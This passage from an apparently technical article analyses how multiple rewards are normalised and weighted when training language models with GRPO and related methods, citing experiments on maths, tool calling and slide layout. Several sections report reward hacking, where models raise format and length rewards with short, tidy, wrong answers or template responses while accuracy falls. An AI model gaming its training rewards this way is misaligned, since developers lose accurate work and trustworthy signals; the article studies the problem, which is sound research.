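| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | Per-reward normalisation |
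|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 1.41 |

When one response earns both rewards and its rival earns neither, GRPO gives the first no more credit than if it had led on only one reward. Liu and colleagues argue that it should get more, and their method, GDPO, gives it twice as much by normalising each reward separately. GDPO applies the weighted formula above, then divides every advantage by the standard deviation across the whole batch. This division keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and it preserves the two-to-one ratio because all prompts share one divisor. Some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without it.

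In this small case, dropping the division by the standard deviation also restores the two-to-one ratio. Liu and colleagues reply that in larger groups, or with more rewards, this change produces far fewer distinct sets of advantages than GDPO does. But adding random noise to every score would also increase the number of distinct sets, so a higher number is an improvement only if the extra distinctions correspond to something the developer cares about.

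One of Liu and colleagues' examples doesn't work as described. It has three responses with $r_1 = (1, 1, 0)$ and $r_2 = (0, 0, 1)$. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero. With equal weights GDPO does too, although Liu and colleagues say its advantages would be non-zero. The second reward is 1 minus the first, so the two have the same spread and their normalised scores cancel for every response. The same happens whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every response.

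With three rewards, the claim can hold. Suppose two of four responses earn only the first reward, the third earns only the second, and the fourth earns only the third. Each response's total is 1, but normalising each reward separately before summing gives the first two responses −0.15 each and the last two +0.15 each, because the last two earned rarer rewards.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to rewards that can take any value. The researchers train models to describe images, with separate rewards for precision, coverage of a reference description and quality of language. Under GRPO, a precise but incomplete caption can tie with a complete but imprecise one, just as the long right answer tied with the short wrong one in the earlier maths example. They report better captions when each reward is normalised separately. But a developer who adds the rewards together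 is asking for those two captions to be treated alike, so the tie is a mistake only if the developer did not mean the two scales to be interchangeable.

### Format and correctness in tool calling

Liu and colleagues tested these ideas fairly directly in a tool-calling experiment with rewards that had very different ranges. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call outside software tools, for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with groups of four responses. The format reward was 1 if all the required fields appeared in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched a reference answer.

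The correctness reward's scale is six times as wide as the format reward's, so its spread could be up to six times as large. The smaller model's results on BFCL-v3, a tool-calling benchmark, are averages over five runs.

| Method (1.5 billion parameters) | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
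| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, so at least part of GRPO's shortfall here was avoidable. The gains were smaller for the larger model, at 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format.

The version without the standard deviation earned about as much correctness reward in training as GDPO did, but never learned the format. An average of 0% means all five runs failed. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the balance between rewards within a group, so the balance between groups is a more likely cause.

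Suppose that in one group two responses score 3 on correctness and two score −3, while in another group all four are equally correct and only one has the right format. Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives the correct responses in the first group an advantage of +1 and the well-formatted response in the second +1.73. Without the division, these advantages are +3 and +0.75, so groups that differ in correctness influence training far more than groups that differ only in format. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

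*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-calling setup and tracked both rewards during training. With GRPO and equal weights, the correctness reward rose quickly and levelled off around steps 25 to 30. The format reward stayed near zero while correctness was rising, then climbed rapidly. The model learned format second, even though putting tags in the right order is surely simpler than choosing the right tool and parameters. *SAW* describes this as a difference in learning speed, but the sixfold difference in the rewards' ranges may account for much of it.

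Their results also weaken the case for GDPO. On BFCL-v4, a later version of the benchmark, GDPO scored higher than GRPO with the smaller model (33.8% to 32.6%) but lower with the larger one (35.6% to 36.3%).

### Rewards that are nearly saturated

He and colleagues object to per-reward normalisation mainly because it gives a reward as much influence after the model has learned it as before. If nearly every response already scores well on one reward and the remaining differences are noise, normalisation stretches those differences to the same size as the real differences on a reward the model is still learning.

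In their four-response example, the first reward is close to saturated. By chance, response 1 scores 0.05 below the average on it and response 2 scores 0.05 above. Normalisation turns these small deviations into −1.41 and +1.41. Only response 1 does well on the second reward, which the model has just begun to earn, so its normalised score there is +1.73 and the other three responses each get −0.58. The two scores add up to +0.32 for response 1 and +0.84 for response 2, so training favours the wrong response.

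GRPO can make the same mistake when the useful signal is small. For example, if four responses score 0.94, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97 on a nearly saturated reward and 0.04, 0, 0 and 0 on a new one, the first response gets an advantage of 0 and the second gets +1.63, matching the GRPO advantages He and colleagues report. The first response gets no credit for scoring 0.03 above the group average on the new reward because, by chance, it scored 0.03 below average on the old one.

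Their solution, stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW), uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$\text{CV}_k = \frac{\text{std}(r_k)}{\text{mean}(r_k)}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}$$

The method recalculates these weights for each batch and applies them to the raw rewards under GRPO or to the normalised rewards under GDPO. In the second GRPO example, the coefficients are about 0.02 and 1.73, so the new reward gets nearly all the weight and response 1 ranks first.

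The standard deviation alone could not do this, because a reward of 0 or 1 has the same standard deviation whether 1 response in 16 earns it or 15 in 16 do, as the table shows.

| Responses earning the reward | Spread | Normalised score if earned | Normalised score if missed | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
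| 15 of 16 | 0.24 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.26 |

Normalisation makes a rare success count heavily, which is useful on a hard problem, but it makes a rare failure count just as heavily. This may be a serious problem when the score comes from a noisy judge, but a failed format check is a real failure, and a developer may well want training to eliminate it. Similarly, when a model earns a safety reward 99% of the time, the last few failures might matter most, yet SAW would give that reward very little weight. The objection to normalisation also doesn't apply to groups in which every response has the same score.

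Another weakness of the coefficient of variation, which He and colleagues acknowledge, is that it depends on where a reward's scale starts. Equal numbers of 0s and 1s give a coefficient of 1, while equal numbers of 1s and 2s give 0.33, although GRPO's advantages are identical for both. Before calculating the coefficient for the correctness reward, which can be negative, He and colleagues shift the scale so that its lowest possible value is close to zero.

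The measured gains are modest:

| Task and model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion parameters | 32.6% | 33.5% | 33.8% | 34.0% |
| Tool calling, 3 billion parameters | 36.3% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 36.6% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, out of 20 | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 19.07 |

These figures average four evaluation runs, which reduces noise in the testing but doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. Several gaps are small enough that a second training run might reverse them. In the summarisation test, the same judging model supplied both the training rewards and the final scores for quality and conciseness, so improvements in those scores could partly reflect that model's biases.

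The training curves are better evidence for the mechanism. In tool calling, adding SAW to GRPO made the format reward rise sharply once correctness had levelled off, and the format reward reached its plateau earlier than with GRPO alone. Correctness improved at about the same pace. SAW adds less than 3% to the time per training step, compared with 159% to 189% for a method that calculates a separate gradient for each reward.

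### Four rewards for slide layout

Developers can also equalise spreads by redesigning the rewards by hand. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AeSlides* when training GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, to lay out presentation slides. Their four rewards covered qualities whose raw measurements have no common scale: how close a slide was to the standard 16:9 shape, how much of it was empty, how badly its elements collided and how unbalanced it looked.

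Pan and colleagues reshaped each measurement into a score between 0 and 1. For the last three, a slide got full marks below one threshold and none above another, with a smooth curve in between. They also used GDPO's normalisation, then trained versions without the reshaping, the normalisation or both. Lower numbers are better in the last three columns.

| Training | Close to 16:9 | Empty space | Collisions | Imbalance |
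|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36% | 0.059 | 0.126 | 1.545 |
| Neither step | 77% | 0.068 | 0.144 | 0.963 |
| Reshaping only | 75% | 0.032 | 0.087 | 1.071 |
| Normalisation only | 84% | 0.039 | 0.136 | 1.277 |
| Both steps | 85% | 0.033 | 0.072 | 1.111 |

Without reshaping or normalisation, balance improved more than in any other version, while empty space and collisions ended worse than before training. The balance reward therefore dominated in outcome. All four rewards came from fixed rules, so ease of measurement cannot explain which results got worse. Reshaping alone fixed both problems. Normalisation alone fixed the empty space but left collisions above their starting level. The two steps together gave the best result on shape and collisions, and human raters scored those slides at 3.56 out of 5, against 3.44 for reshaping alone and 3.31 for the untrained model.

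Reshaping probably helped for a reason besides scale. Its thresholds stop the reward from varying between slides that are equally good or equally bad, whereas normalisation amplifies any differences that remain.

Pan and colleagues also tried having GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, give each rendered slide a single overall score. In about 30% of groups, all eight slides got the same score, so the group had no spread and training discarded it. With the four rules and normalisation, this happened in 0.14% of groups. A judge that gives similar scores to everything has little influence on training, even if its scores are sound, and in this respect a precise rule has an advantage over a vague one.

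### Correlated rewards

Equal spreads do not guarantee equal influence when rewards overlap. If two rewards favour nearly the same responses, they push in the same direction and a third reward has to compete with both. With $\rho_{ij}$ for the correlation between two rewards, Ichihara and colleagues' formula for $n$ normalised rewards is

$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \rho_{ij}}{\sqrt{n + \sum_j \sum_{l \ne j} \rho_{jl}}}$$

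The idealised update can never lower either of two equally weighted, normalised rewards, but it can lower a reward when there are three. In the hypothetical maths model that lost accuracy when its developer added a format reward, accuracy had a correlation of −0.6 with both brevity and format, and the brevity and format rewards were identical. The numerator for accuracy is $1 - 0.6 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so accuracy still falls after per-reward normalisation.

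One remedy is to decorrelate the rewards, which means adjusting for their overlap as well as their spreads. If $C$ is the matrix of correlations between the rewards, the weights

$$w = C^{-1}\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, give every normalised reward the same correlation with the advantage. In the maths example brevity and format are exact duplicates, so $C$ has no ordinary inverse. The standard substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives each of them half the weight of accuracy. The numerator for accuracy becomes $1 - 0.3 - 0.3 = 0.4$, and accuracy rises.

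This fix needs reliable estimates of the correlations among the rewards, and four responses are too few to provide them. A developer would need to pool many prompts, but two rewards may conflict on some prompts and agree on others. The weights can also become negative. If one reward has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, and those two have a correlation of 0.4, the formula gives the first reward a weight of −1.67 and the others +1.67 each. Training would then favour the response that scored worse on the first reward when two responses were equal on the other two.

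Overlap can also be useful. When Pan and colleagues removed the reward for filling empty space, visual balance also got worse, from 1.111 to 1.275, even though the reward for balance was still in place. If both rewards are imperfect measures of a good layout, their agreement may be the best available evidence of which slides are good, but decorrelation would treat that overlap as double counting.

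## Why rewards that are easy to earn are learned first

Neither normalisation nor decorrelation can create a difference between responses that all have the same score. If all eight responses to a maths problem are wrong, the correctness reward adds nothing to that group's update, and the format and length rewards alone determine it. The model therefore learns first from rewards it already earns some of the time. Whether this does lasting harm depends largely on whether earning the early reward makes the later one harder to earn.

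### What counts as easy

The claim that models learn easy rewards first is circular if "easy" only means that the reward rose first. We need a measure of ease that doesn't come from the run we want to explain. One such measure is how often the model earns the reward before training. Another is how many steps the model needs to learn the reward when trained on it alone.

The first measure helps explain some puzzling results. In the tool-calling experiment where correctness levelled off before format rose, the smaller model started with a lower score for format than for correctness, so format was the harder reward by this measure. In mathematics, Liu and colleagues saw the more familiar order, with length improving before correctness.

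For the second measure, Xin, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a format reward alone (*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, 2025). The model's accuracy rose for about 15 steps and then barely changed, while the same model trained on correctness kept improving. By this measure format is easy, since the model soon learned nearly everything it could learn from the reward. The two measures can give different results, because a model may rarely use the required tags at first and still learn to use them within a few steps.

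### Successes within a group

Suppose a reward is 1 or 0 and the policy earns it with probability $p$ on a given prompt. The reward's variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.02 at 2%. A group of $N$ responses gives a signal about this reward only if it contains both a success and a failure. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, give the probability of this as

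$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

About 99% of groups of eight contain both a success and a failure when the success rate is 50%, but only about 15% do when it is 2%. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that if a reward's standard deviation on a prompt is small, the expected gradient is close to zero, whatever the average reward is.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how fast such a reward rises under GRPO. They simplify the policy to two kinds of response, successes and failures. In a very large group, a success has an advantage of $(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and a failure has $-p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the gap between them is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The average push on the log-odds of success is $p(1-p)$ times this gap, or $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A small change in the log-odds changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, which gives

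$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Solving the equation shows that the time needed to go from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\,\big[\varphi(p_1) - \varphi(p_0)\big], \qquad \varphi(p) = \frac{2p-1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The last two columns of the table apply these formulas, taking a reward that starts at 50% as the unit.

| Starting success rate | Groups of eight with both outcomes | Speed at the start | Time to reach 90% |
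|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.22 | 2.0 |
| 2% | 15% | 0.022 | 3.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.0003 | 12.8 |

A reward that starts at 2% rises about 46 times more slowly at first than one that starts at 50%. With groups of eight, the ratio is about 117, because most groups contain no success for the 2% reward. A reward that starts at zero never rises in this model, but in a real run, training on other prompts or rewards might produce the first success.

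Zhu and colleagues provide some experimental support by changing the success rate directly. When only one or two of eight attempts at a programming task succeeded, they restarted the model partway through a successful attempt. When six or seven succeeded, they restarted it partway through a failed one. Both changes move the success rate towards 50%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Qwen3-14B trained this way took 170 steps to match the best score that ordinary training reached at step 300. They saw similar speed-ups with three other models, but did not repeat the training runs.

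The formula is symmetric, so a reward the model earns 98% of the time gives little signal, just like one it rarely earns. An easy reward should therefore lose influence once the model has learned it, and the harder reward should gain relative influence. This mechanism predicts the order in which rewards are learned, but does not by itself predict that one will dominate permanently.

The relevant success rate is the one for each prompt, which an average across prompts can hide. If a model always solves half its problems and never solves the rest, its average is 50%, but no group of answers to the same problem contains both successes and failures. This probably affects correctness more than format, because correctness depends more on the problem.

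With a summed reward, groups that give no signal about correctness still affect training. At 2% correctness and 50% correct format, 85% of groups have no right answer, but nearly all of these contain answers that differ in format. Developers who discard groups with identical total rewards will therefore keep them. The covariance law predicts no change in accuracy on the prompts for these groups, but if the model learns to write less on them, it can also write less on problems it could have solved.

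### How Qwen3-4B lost accuracy

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the clearest report of an easy reward doing this kind of damage. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 maths problems, using groups of eight responses of up to 3,000 tokens each. The accuracy reward was 1 for the right final answer, and the format reward was 1 if the reasoning and the answer were inside the required tags. The length reward was 1 for up to 2,800 tokens and fell steadily to 0 at 3,000. All three had a fixed weight of 1.

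Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Responses became much shorter, even though shortening them below 2,800 tokens earned no extra length reward.

Yuan and colleagues explain the collapse in two stages. The first is profile aliasing, their name for ties like the earlier one between a long right answer and a short wrong one. In this case, a right answer without the required tags ties with a wrong answer that has them, if both are short enough. Right answers without the tags were common at the start. On MATH-500, the untrained model answered 86.4% of problems correctly but used the required format only 47.6% of the time, so at least 38.8% of its responses were right but badly formatted.

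The second stage is shortcut lock-in. Once short, tidy, wrong responses become common, fewer groups contain a right answer, so accuracy gets less signal and is harder to recover. Rad and colleagues' analysis suggests how this process could start. When several kinds of response earn the same above-average reward, GRPO favours the one that was already most common. If tidy wrong answers become slightly more common than untidy right ones that earn the same total reward, the gap can therefore grow.

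Lock-in should not be absolute, however. If every problem had a 9% success rate, 53% of groups of eight responses would still contain both right and wrong answers, down from 91% at a 25.8% success rate. Once nearly every response earns the format and length rewards, the responses in those groups differ mainly in correctness, and a single right answer among eight gets an advantage of +2.65. Recovery should be hardest on problems where the success rate has dropped almost to zero, such as those that need long working. The final results are consistent with this, since accuracy fell by a sixth on MATH-500 (from 86.4% to 72.0%) but by about three quarters on the much harder AIME 2024 (from 26.0% to 6.8%).

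Averaged over three benchmarks, Qwen3-4B started with 55.9% accuracy and only 25.6% correct format, so starting success rates do not explain why format rose so quickly. A more likely explanation is that the same tags work for every problem, so updates from different prompts reinforce one another, while getting the right answer takes different steps on each problem. The simplified policy in the speed formula treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out this reinforcement.

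### Weights that favour the lagging reward

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. It gives each of the $K$ rewards a priority $U_i$ and scales the weights so that they average 1:

$$U_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar{\mu} - \mu_i)\big)\left(1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}\right)\text{softplus}(-k_p\,\Delta_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{K\,U_i}{\sum_j U_j}$$

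Here $\mu_i$ is a moving average of reward $i$, $\bar{\mu}$ is the mean of those averages, $\sigma_i$ is the reward's spread across recent batches and $\Delta_i$ is its latest change. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the other constants set how strongly each factor counts. The function $\text{softplus}(x) = \ln(1 + e^x)$ is smooth, positive and increasing. The first factor is large when a reward lags behind the others, the second when it is unstable and the third when it has stalled or fallen.

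Suppose accuracy settled at 0.09 while format and length settled at 0.94. If all three were yes-or-no rewards and the constants were those from the maths experiment, AMRP would give accuracy a weight of 2.87 and the other two about 0.07 each. The method doesn't account for which reward the developer cares about most, so if format lagged behind the others, it would give format the most weight.

The table gives averages over MATH-500, AMC and AIME. DRBO is an earlier method for adjusting weights, and the version here gives more weight to rewards that have recently improved most.

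| Training (Qwen3-4B) | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9% | 25.6% | 56.4% | 46.0% |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| Fixed weights, accuracy doubled relative to the others | 45.9% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 80.1% |
| DRBO | 51.2% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 80.7% |
| AMRP | 60.7% | 70.2% | 69.3% | 66.8% |

AMRP was the only method in the table that left the model more accurate than before training. But its 60.7% came from the best of the settings Yuan and colleagues tried, and the worst gave 54.5%, slightly below the untrained model. Each result comes from a single training run, and AIME has only 30 distinct problems, so each problem accounts for more than three percentage points of the score.

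### Whether the equal-weight run was hacked

Yuan and colleagues call the failure "aggregation-induced reward hacking", because each reward measured something useful and the harm came from adding them together. The equal-weight run did improve the mean score it was trained to maximise, reaching 75.4%, compared with 46.0% for the untrained model and 66.8% for AMRP. Developers who really valued accuracy, format and length equally should prefer it to the AMRP run.

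However, the equal-weight run did not maximise its own objective. DRBO and the fixed weights that favoured accuracy both beat it on all three averages. Unless those gaps are noise, the equal-weight run finished behind the Pareto front, and its accuracy could have been at least 13.6 points higher without doing worse on format or length. "Hacking" is a slightly misleading name, since the policy got stuck at a mediocre total when it could have reached a better one.

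AMRP's further gain over DRBO looks more like a true trade-off. AMRP scored 9.6 points higher on accuracy, but about 25 points lower on format and 26 lower on length. Hard problems often need more than 3,000 tokens of working, and a response that reaches that limit is cut off before its closing tags and also misses the length reward. On AIME, 32.0% of AMRP's answers were right, compared with 17.9% of DRBO's, but only 42.7% of AMRP's responses had the right format, compared with 91.4% of DRBO's.

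The training algorithm also mattered. With equal weights, Qwen3-4B ended at 52.5% accuracy under GDPO and 54.3% under PPO, an older algorithm that compares responses with a learned estimate of the expected reward. Neither GDPO nor GRPO can extract a correctness signal from a group with no right answer, so such groups probably do not fully explain the collapse. The learning rate was also ten times the one Xin and colleagues used, which may have made the change more abrupt.

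Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, found a similar loss in an experiment with two or three training seeds per method. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with rewards for correctness and length, giving the full length reward up to 1,024 tokens and none beyond 2,048. GRPO on the plain sum of the two rewards cut average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 47.8% to 33.2%. Accuracy hardly changed on MATH-500 but fell from 50.0% to 8.3% on AIME. SAW, which weights rewards by their coefficient of variation, kept average accuracy at 47.4% with responses of almost the same average length (855 tokens, compared with 834 for GRPO).

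Wang and colleagues' method multiplies each weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the fraction of the reward's range that the model already earns. With $\gamma = 0.75$, a length reward at 95% gets about 18% of the weight of a correctness reward at 50%. A run with this method reached 49.9% accuracy at 856 tokens. Most of the accuracy lost with the plain sum was therefore avoidable, and shorter responses alone don't explain it.

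### When an easy reward helps a harder one

Yuan and colleagues' second maths model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, became more accurate under the same equal reward weights that harmed Qwen3-4B. Average accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.9%, format from 19.9% to 97.8% and length from 68.5% to 97.8%. Accuracy started further behind length than in Qwen3-4B, so a large difference in ease is not enough to make the harder reward fall. Qwen3-4B may have had more accuracy to lose because it could already solve many problems, some with long working.

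Yuan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores from a reward model. Weighting the scores equally raised all three by 17 to 24 points, and AMRP added less than a point to each. This is good evidence that a plain sum can raise every score in it. However, the scores were highly correlated and the same reward model supplied them for both training and the final evaluation, so the gains are only weak evidence about the quality of the responses.

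Rewards can rise together without helping one another, so researchers need a comparison run without a reward to show that it helps the others. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) includes this comparison for a model that turns written problems into optimisation code. RL raised the model's score from 34.1% to 41.7% with a reward only for correct answers, and to 48.5% when format received half the weight. Accuracy was higher in the second run even though the paper describes it as reward hacking, because the model wrote simple code to collect the format reward. Giving format a smaller share of the weight raised the score further.

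In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026), adding a perception reward to the accuracy and format rewards similarly raised the model's accuracy at ranking cartoon captions from 58.0% to 60.8%.

Xin and colleagues went further and left out the correctness reward. Their length reward was highest at half the maximum length, so it discouraged both very short and very long responses. The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

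| Model | Before training | Correctness only | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% |

For the first two models, the easy rewards produced about as much accuracy as the hard one. Xin and colleagues conclude that RL mostly brings out abilities the model already has. Part of the gain may also come from making answers easier to extract, because a checker can only credit an answer it can find. Before training, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base scored 1.0% on MATH-500 in Xin and colleagues' test and 21.0% in Yuan and colleagues', which suggests that the prompt or the answer-extraction method made a large difference. If a format reward makes more correct answers readable, the model earns the correctness reward more often,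 and more groups provide a useful signal.

### Two rewards without correct answers

Two flawed rewards can also restrain each other. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems without telling it which answers were right. They normalised two rewards separately and then added them: the share of responses in the group that gave the same final answer, and self-certainty, which measures how confidently the model predicted each token. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

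| Training | Peak accuracy | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 75.0% at step 60 | 0% at step 140 |
| Self-certainty only | 72.9% at step 40 | 0% from step 200 |
| Both | 73.2% at step 40 | 56.6% at step 240, 1.1% at step 260 |
| Both, with an extra penalty | 73.0% at step 60 | 64.9% at step 340 |

When trained on agreement alone, the model learned to write long responses that ended in the same answer. When trained on self-certainty alone, it produced confident templates of about 100 tokens. Combining the rewards delayed the collapse, probably because long, uncertain responses scored lower on self-certainty and templates with different answers scored lower on agreement. But a short, confident template that always gives the same answer can earn both rewards, and the combined run eventually collapsed into short, template-like responses.

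The extra penalty, called KL-Cov, limits how much the model's predictions change on the 2% of tokens that contribute most to making those predictions less varied. The penalty was not enough on its own, since accuracy still fell below 1% after step 200 when the model was trained on self-certainty with KL-Cov. When the 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the two rewards without the penalty, its accuracy on GSM8K was still 80.4% at step 340, though its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from a peak of 64.6% to 47.4%. Joarder and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the exact step at which a run collapsed may not mean much.

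## Whether weights, conditions and constraints change which reward wins

Liu and colleagues argue that reducing the weight of an easy reward often fails to stop it from taking over a run, and that it works better to give the easy reward only when the response has earned the harder one. Their mathematics experiment supports the second claim for GDPO but much less clearly for GRPO. The weights in that experiment also had more effect than the paper suggests.

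### A 4,000-token limit

Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level maths problems, sampling 16 responses of up to 8,000 tokens for each problem. One reward was 1 for a correct final answer, and the other was 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO. Correctness dipped over the same period, then recovered better under GDPO. Under GRPO, it started to fall again after about step 400, while the longest response in each batch grew sharply.

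The table gives results on AIME, the hardest of the five test sets. "Over-long" is the share of responses above 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over-long before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

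GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for every model, but every run left the model less accurate than it was before training. On easier problems, accuracy fell little or not at all. On AMC, another set of competition problems, GDPO raised the smallest model's accuracy from 62.0% to 69.0% and cut over-long responses from 67.5% to 2.3%. The length reward therefore dominated early in training, but it reduced final accuracy mainly on problems that needed long reasoning.

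### Lower weights and a conditioned reward

Liu and colleagues next lowered the weight on length for DeepSeek-R1-7B while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also repeated the runs with a conditioned length reward, which is 1 only if the response is short enough and its answer is correct. Each cell gives AIME accuracy, then the share of responses that were too long.

| Weight on length | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
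|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

With the plain reward, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of over-long responses, and only 0.25 clearly raised it. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that lower weights often fail. But under plain GRPO, accuracy rose with every cut. The three-point gain on 30 problems may be noise, but it doesn't suggest that the weights had no effect.

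The rewards themselves may explain why the share of over-long responses hardly changed. A response over the limit always loses the length reward, so going over raises the expected total reward only if the extra working raises the chance of a right answer by more than the weight on length. At a weight of 1, this is impossible. At 0.5, the extra working must add more than 50 percentage points, which is probably rare when responses in training stop at 8,000 tokens. So a model that stays short at these weights is probably increasing its total reward, however easy or hard each reward is to earn.

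### Why a condition has a different effect

Write $p_s$ for the chance that a short response is right, $p_l$ for the chance that a long one is right and $w$ for the weight on length. Long working has the higher expected total when

$$\text{plain: } p_l - p_s > w, \qquad \text{conditioned: } p_l > (1 + w)\,p_s$$

Whether long working earns more reward depends on the difference it makes to the chance of a right answer under the plain reward, and on the ratio of the two chances under the conditioned reward. Suppose long working raises the chance of a right answer from 5% to 15% on a hard problem and from 80% to 95% on an easy one. Any plain weight low enough to favour long working on the hard problem also favours it on the easy one, because the gain in percentage points is larger there. A conditioned reward with a weight of 1 favours long working on the hard problem, where it triples the chance,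 but not on the easy one, where it raises the chance by less than a fifth. The results fit this pattern, since conditioned GDPO at that weight went over the limit on 12.3% of AIME responses and 1.4% of responses on the easier MATH set.

GRPO's normalisation gives a second reason. If a group's 16 answers are all wrong, each short one scores $w$ and each long one scores 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels $w$, so when half the answers are short, the advantages are +1 for short answers and −1 for long ones whether the weight is 1 or 0.25. Under the conditioned reward, every wrong answer scores 0, so such a group no longer pushes the model towards brevity. GDPO applies the weight after normalising, so a smaller weight weakens the push from these groups.

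With GDPO, the condition raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, slightly above the 55.4% before training, and kept the share of over-long responses far below its original 85.6%. With GRPO, lowering the length weight worked better than adding the condition at full weight. The condition raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, but plain GRPO with a length weight of 0.25 reached the same accuracy with far fewer over-long responses. Averaged over all five test sets, the lower-weight run was also more accurate than the conditioned run (68.8% against 68.3%) and had fewer over-long responses (2.1% against 10.7%).

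*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) supports conditioning with a separate experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in which giving the length reward only for right answers led to higher accuracy and shorter responses than giving it for all answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL training, argues that changing the weights only moves reward hacking elsewhere. Its example resembles Qwen3-4B's collapse in that the total reward rose while accuracy fell. But Liu and colleagues' weight sweep suggests that a better weight can recover some of the accuracy lost in such cases.

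### What a condition costs

If a response can earn the second reward only by earning the first, the second gives no signal in groups where no response earns the first. Most groups are like this when the success rate on the first reward is as low as 2%. The lost signal matters most when the second reward is easier and would have helped the model earn the first, as format rewards sometimes do.

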